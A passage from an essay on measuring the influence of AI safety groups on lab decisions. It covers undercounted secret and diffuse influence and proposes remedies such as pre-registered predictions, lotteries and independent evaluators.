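### Influence that people fail to claim

Communities can also underestimate their impact, because an adviser may have changed a lab's decision and promised to tell nobody. If the group with 40 ideas had two more successes that it had to keep secret, its true rate would be 15 percent instead of 10. But labs may also have quietly adopted some of the ideas that nobody pressed, so secrecy hides a real effect only if secret adoption is more common among the pressed ideas. That is plausible, since a lab has more reason to hide an outsider's advice than its own thinking.

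Diffuse influence is easy to forget because it passes through so many people. In November 2006 FHI started a group blog called Overcoming Bias, which Sandberg says became a seed for LessWrong. Paul Christiano was active on LessWrong by 2010, and he later helped develop RLHF at OpenAI. An engineer who used RLHF on a chatbot in 2022 would have had no reason to mention an Oxford blog, and may never have heard of it. This history shows only contact at each step, and Christiano might well have reached the same idea without LessWrong. But if the blog did matter, interviews at OpenAI would not reveal it.

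Prevented decisions are even harder to count. Suppose ten of the group's 40 ideas asked the lab not to do something, such as release a model's weights. If the lab agrees, nothing happens, and the group may never learn whether the lab had seriously considered a release. An evaluator who counts only new policies would record all ten as failures.

These omissions don't predictably cancel out the over-claiming. Public lists of successes probably overstate what their authors achieved, while some of the most effective private advisers appear on no list. A funder who relied on the lists would therefore give too much to people who are good at describing their influence and too little to effective advisers who work in private.

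### Remedies

A group can best guard against misjudging its impact by writing down each attempt to influence a lab before anyone knows the result. A useful entry would give the date, the lab, the idea in one testable sentence, and the estimated probability that the lab will act on it within a year, with and without the group's effort. It should also state what would count as adoption, so that the group can't later count a vague resemblance as a success. If an attempt is confidential, the group could give the entry to a third party who publishes only the totals.

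A group with more ideas than time could choose by lottery which ones to press first. The pressed and unpressed ideas would then be comparable without anyone having to argue that they were well matched. But to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in adoption from 10 to 20 percent, an evaluator would need about 200 ideas of each kind, far more than one group could press. Several groups would have to pool their records, and they would still have to exclude from the lottery any idea too urgent to leave to chance.

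Publishing failures takes less effort. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, announced in December 2020 that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Few organisations in any field admit this about their main project, though the admission concerned research, not persuading labs. FORRT's record of psychology replications lists failed attempts beside successful ones. Without it, a reader might easily find the 2021 replication of Fischhoff and miss the other two.

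Evaluators should have no stake in the answer. A consultant who hopes for the funder's next contract has one, and so does a hostile journalist. If nobody neutral is available, two people with opposite interests can examine the same records. The evaluators of the health campaign in Ghana did something similar when they had people argue for and against the campaign's influence.

The adviser and the lab's staff have to answer separately. Before asking anyone how much they contributed, the evaluator should have them name everyone else involved, which reduced over-claiming in the MBA groups. Lepper, Mueller-Gastell and Wang (2023) found in *(Over)claiming Credit in Collaborations* that letting teammates discuss their contributions first also reduced it. To allow that discussion and still keep the accounts independent, the evaluator can collect each side's written answers before they compare notes,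 then record who changed what.

Some organisations already do part of this. Open Philanthropy asks its staff to estimate the probability of outcomes they expect from a grant, and reported in 2022 that, across several hundred predictions, events had happened roughly as often as staff forecast. These predictions are often about whether a grantee will reach a milestone, which is much easier to score than whether a lab changed its mind. GiveWell's estimates of what other funders would have paid for more closely resemble the 40 ideas nobody pressed.

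No AI safety organisation appears to have published a complete list of its requests to labs, including those refused, along with a comparison group. An evaluator could start with talks and proposals from a period such as the first half of 2023, when Beth Barnes and others were suggesting safety standards. They could collect every request made to a lab in those months, hide who made each one, and ask former lab staff which requests they had heard of and which the lab had acted on.
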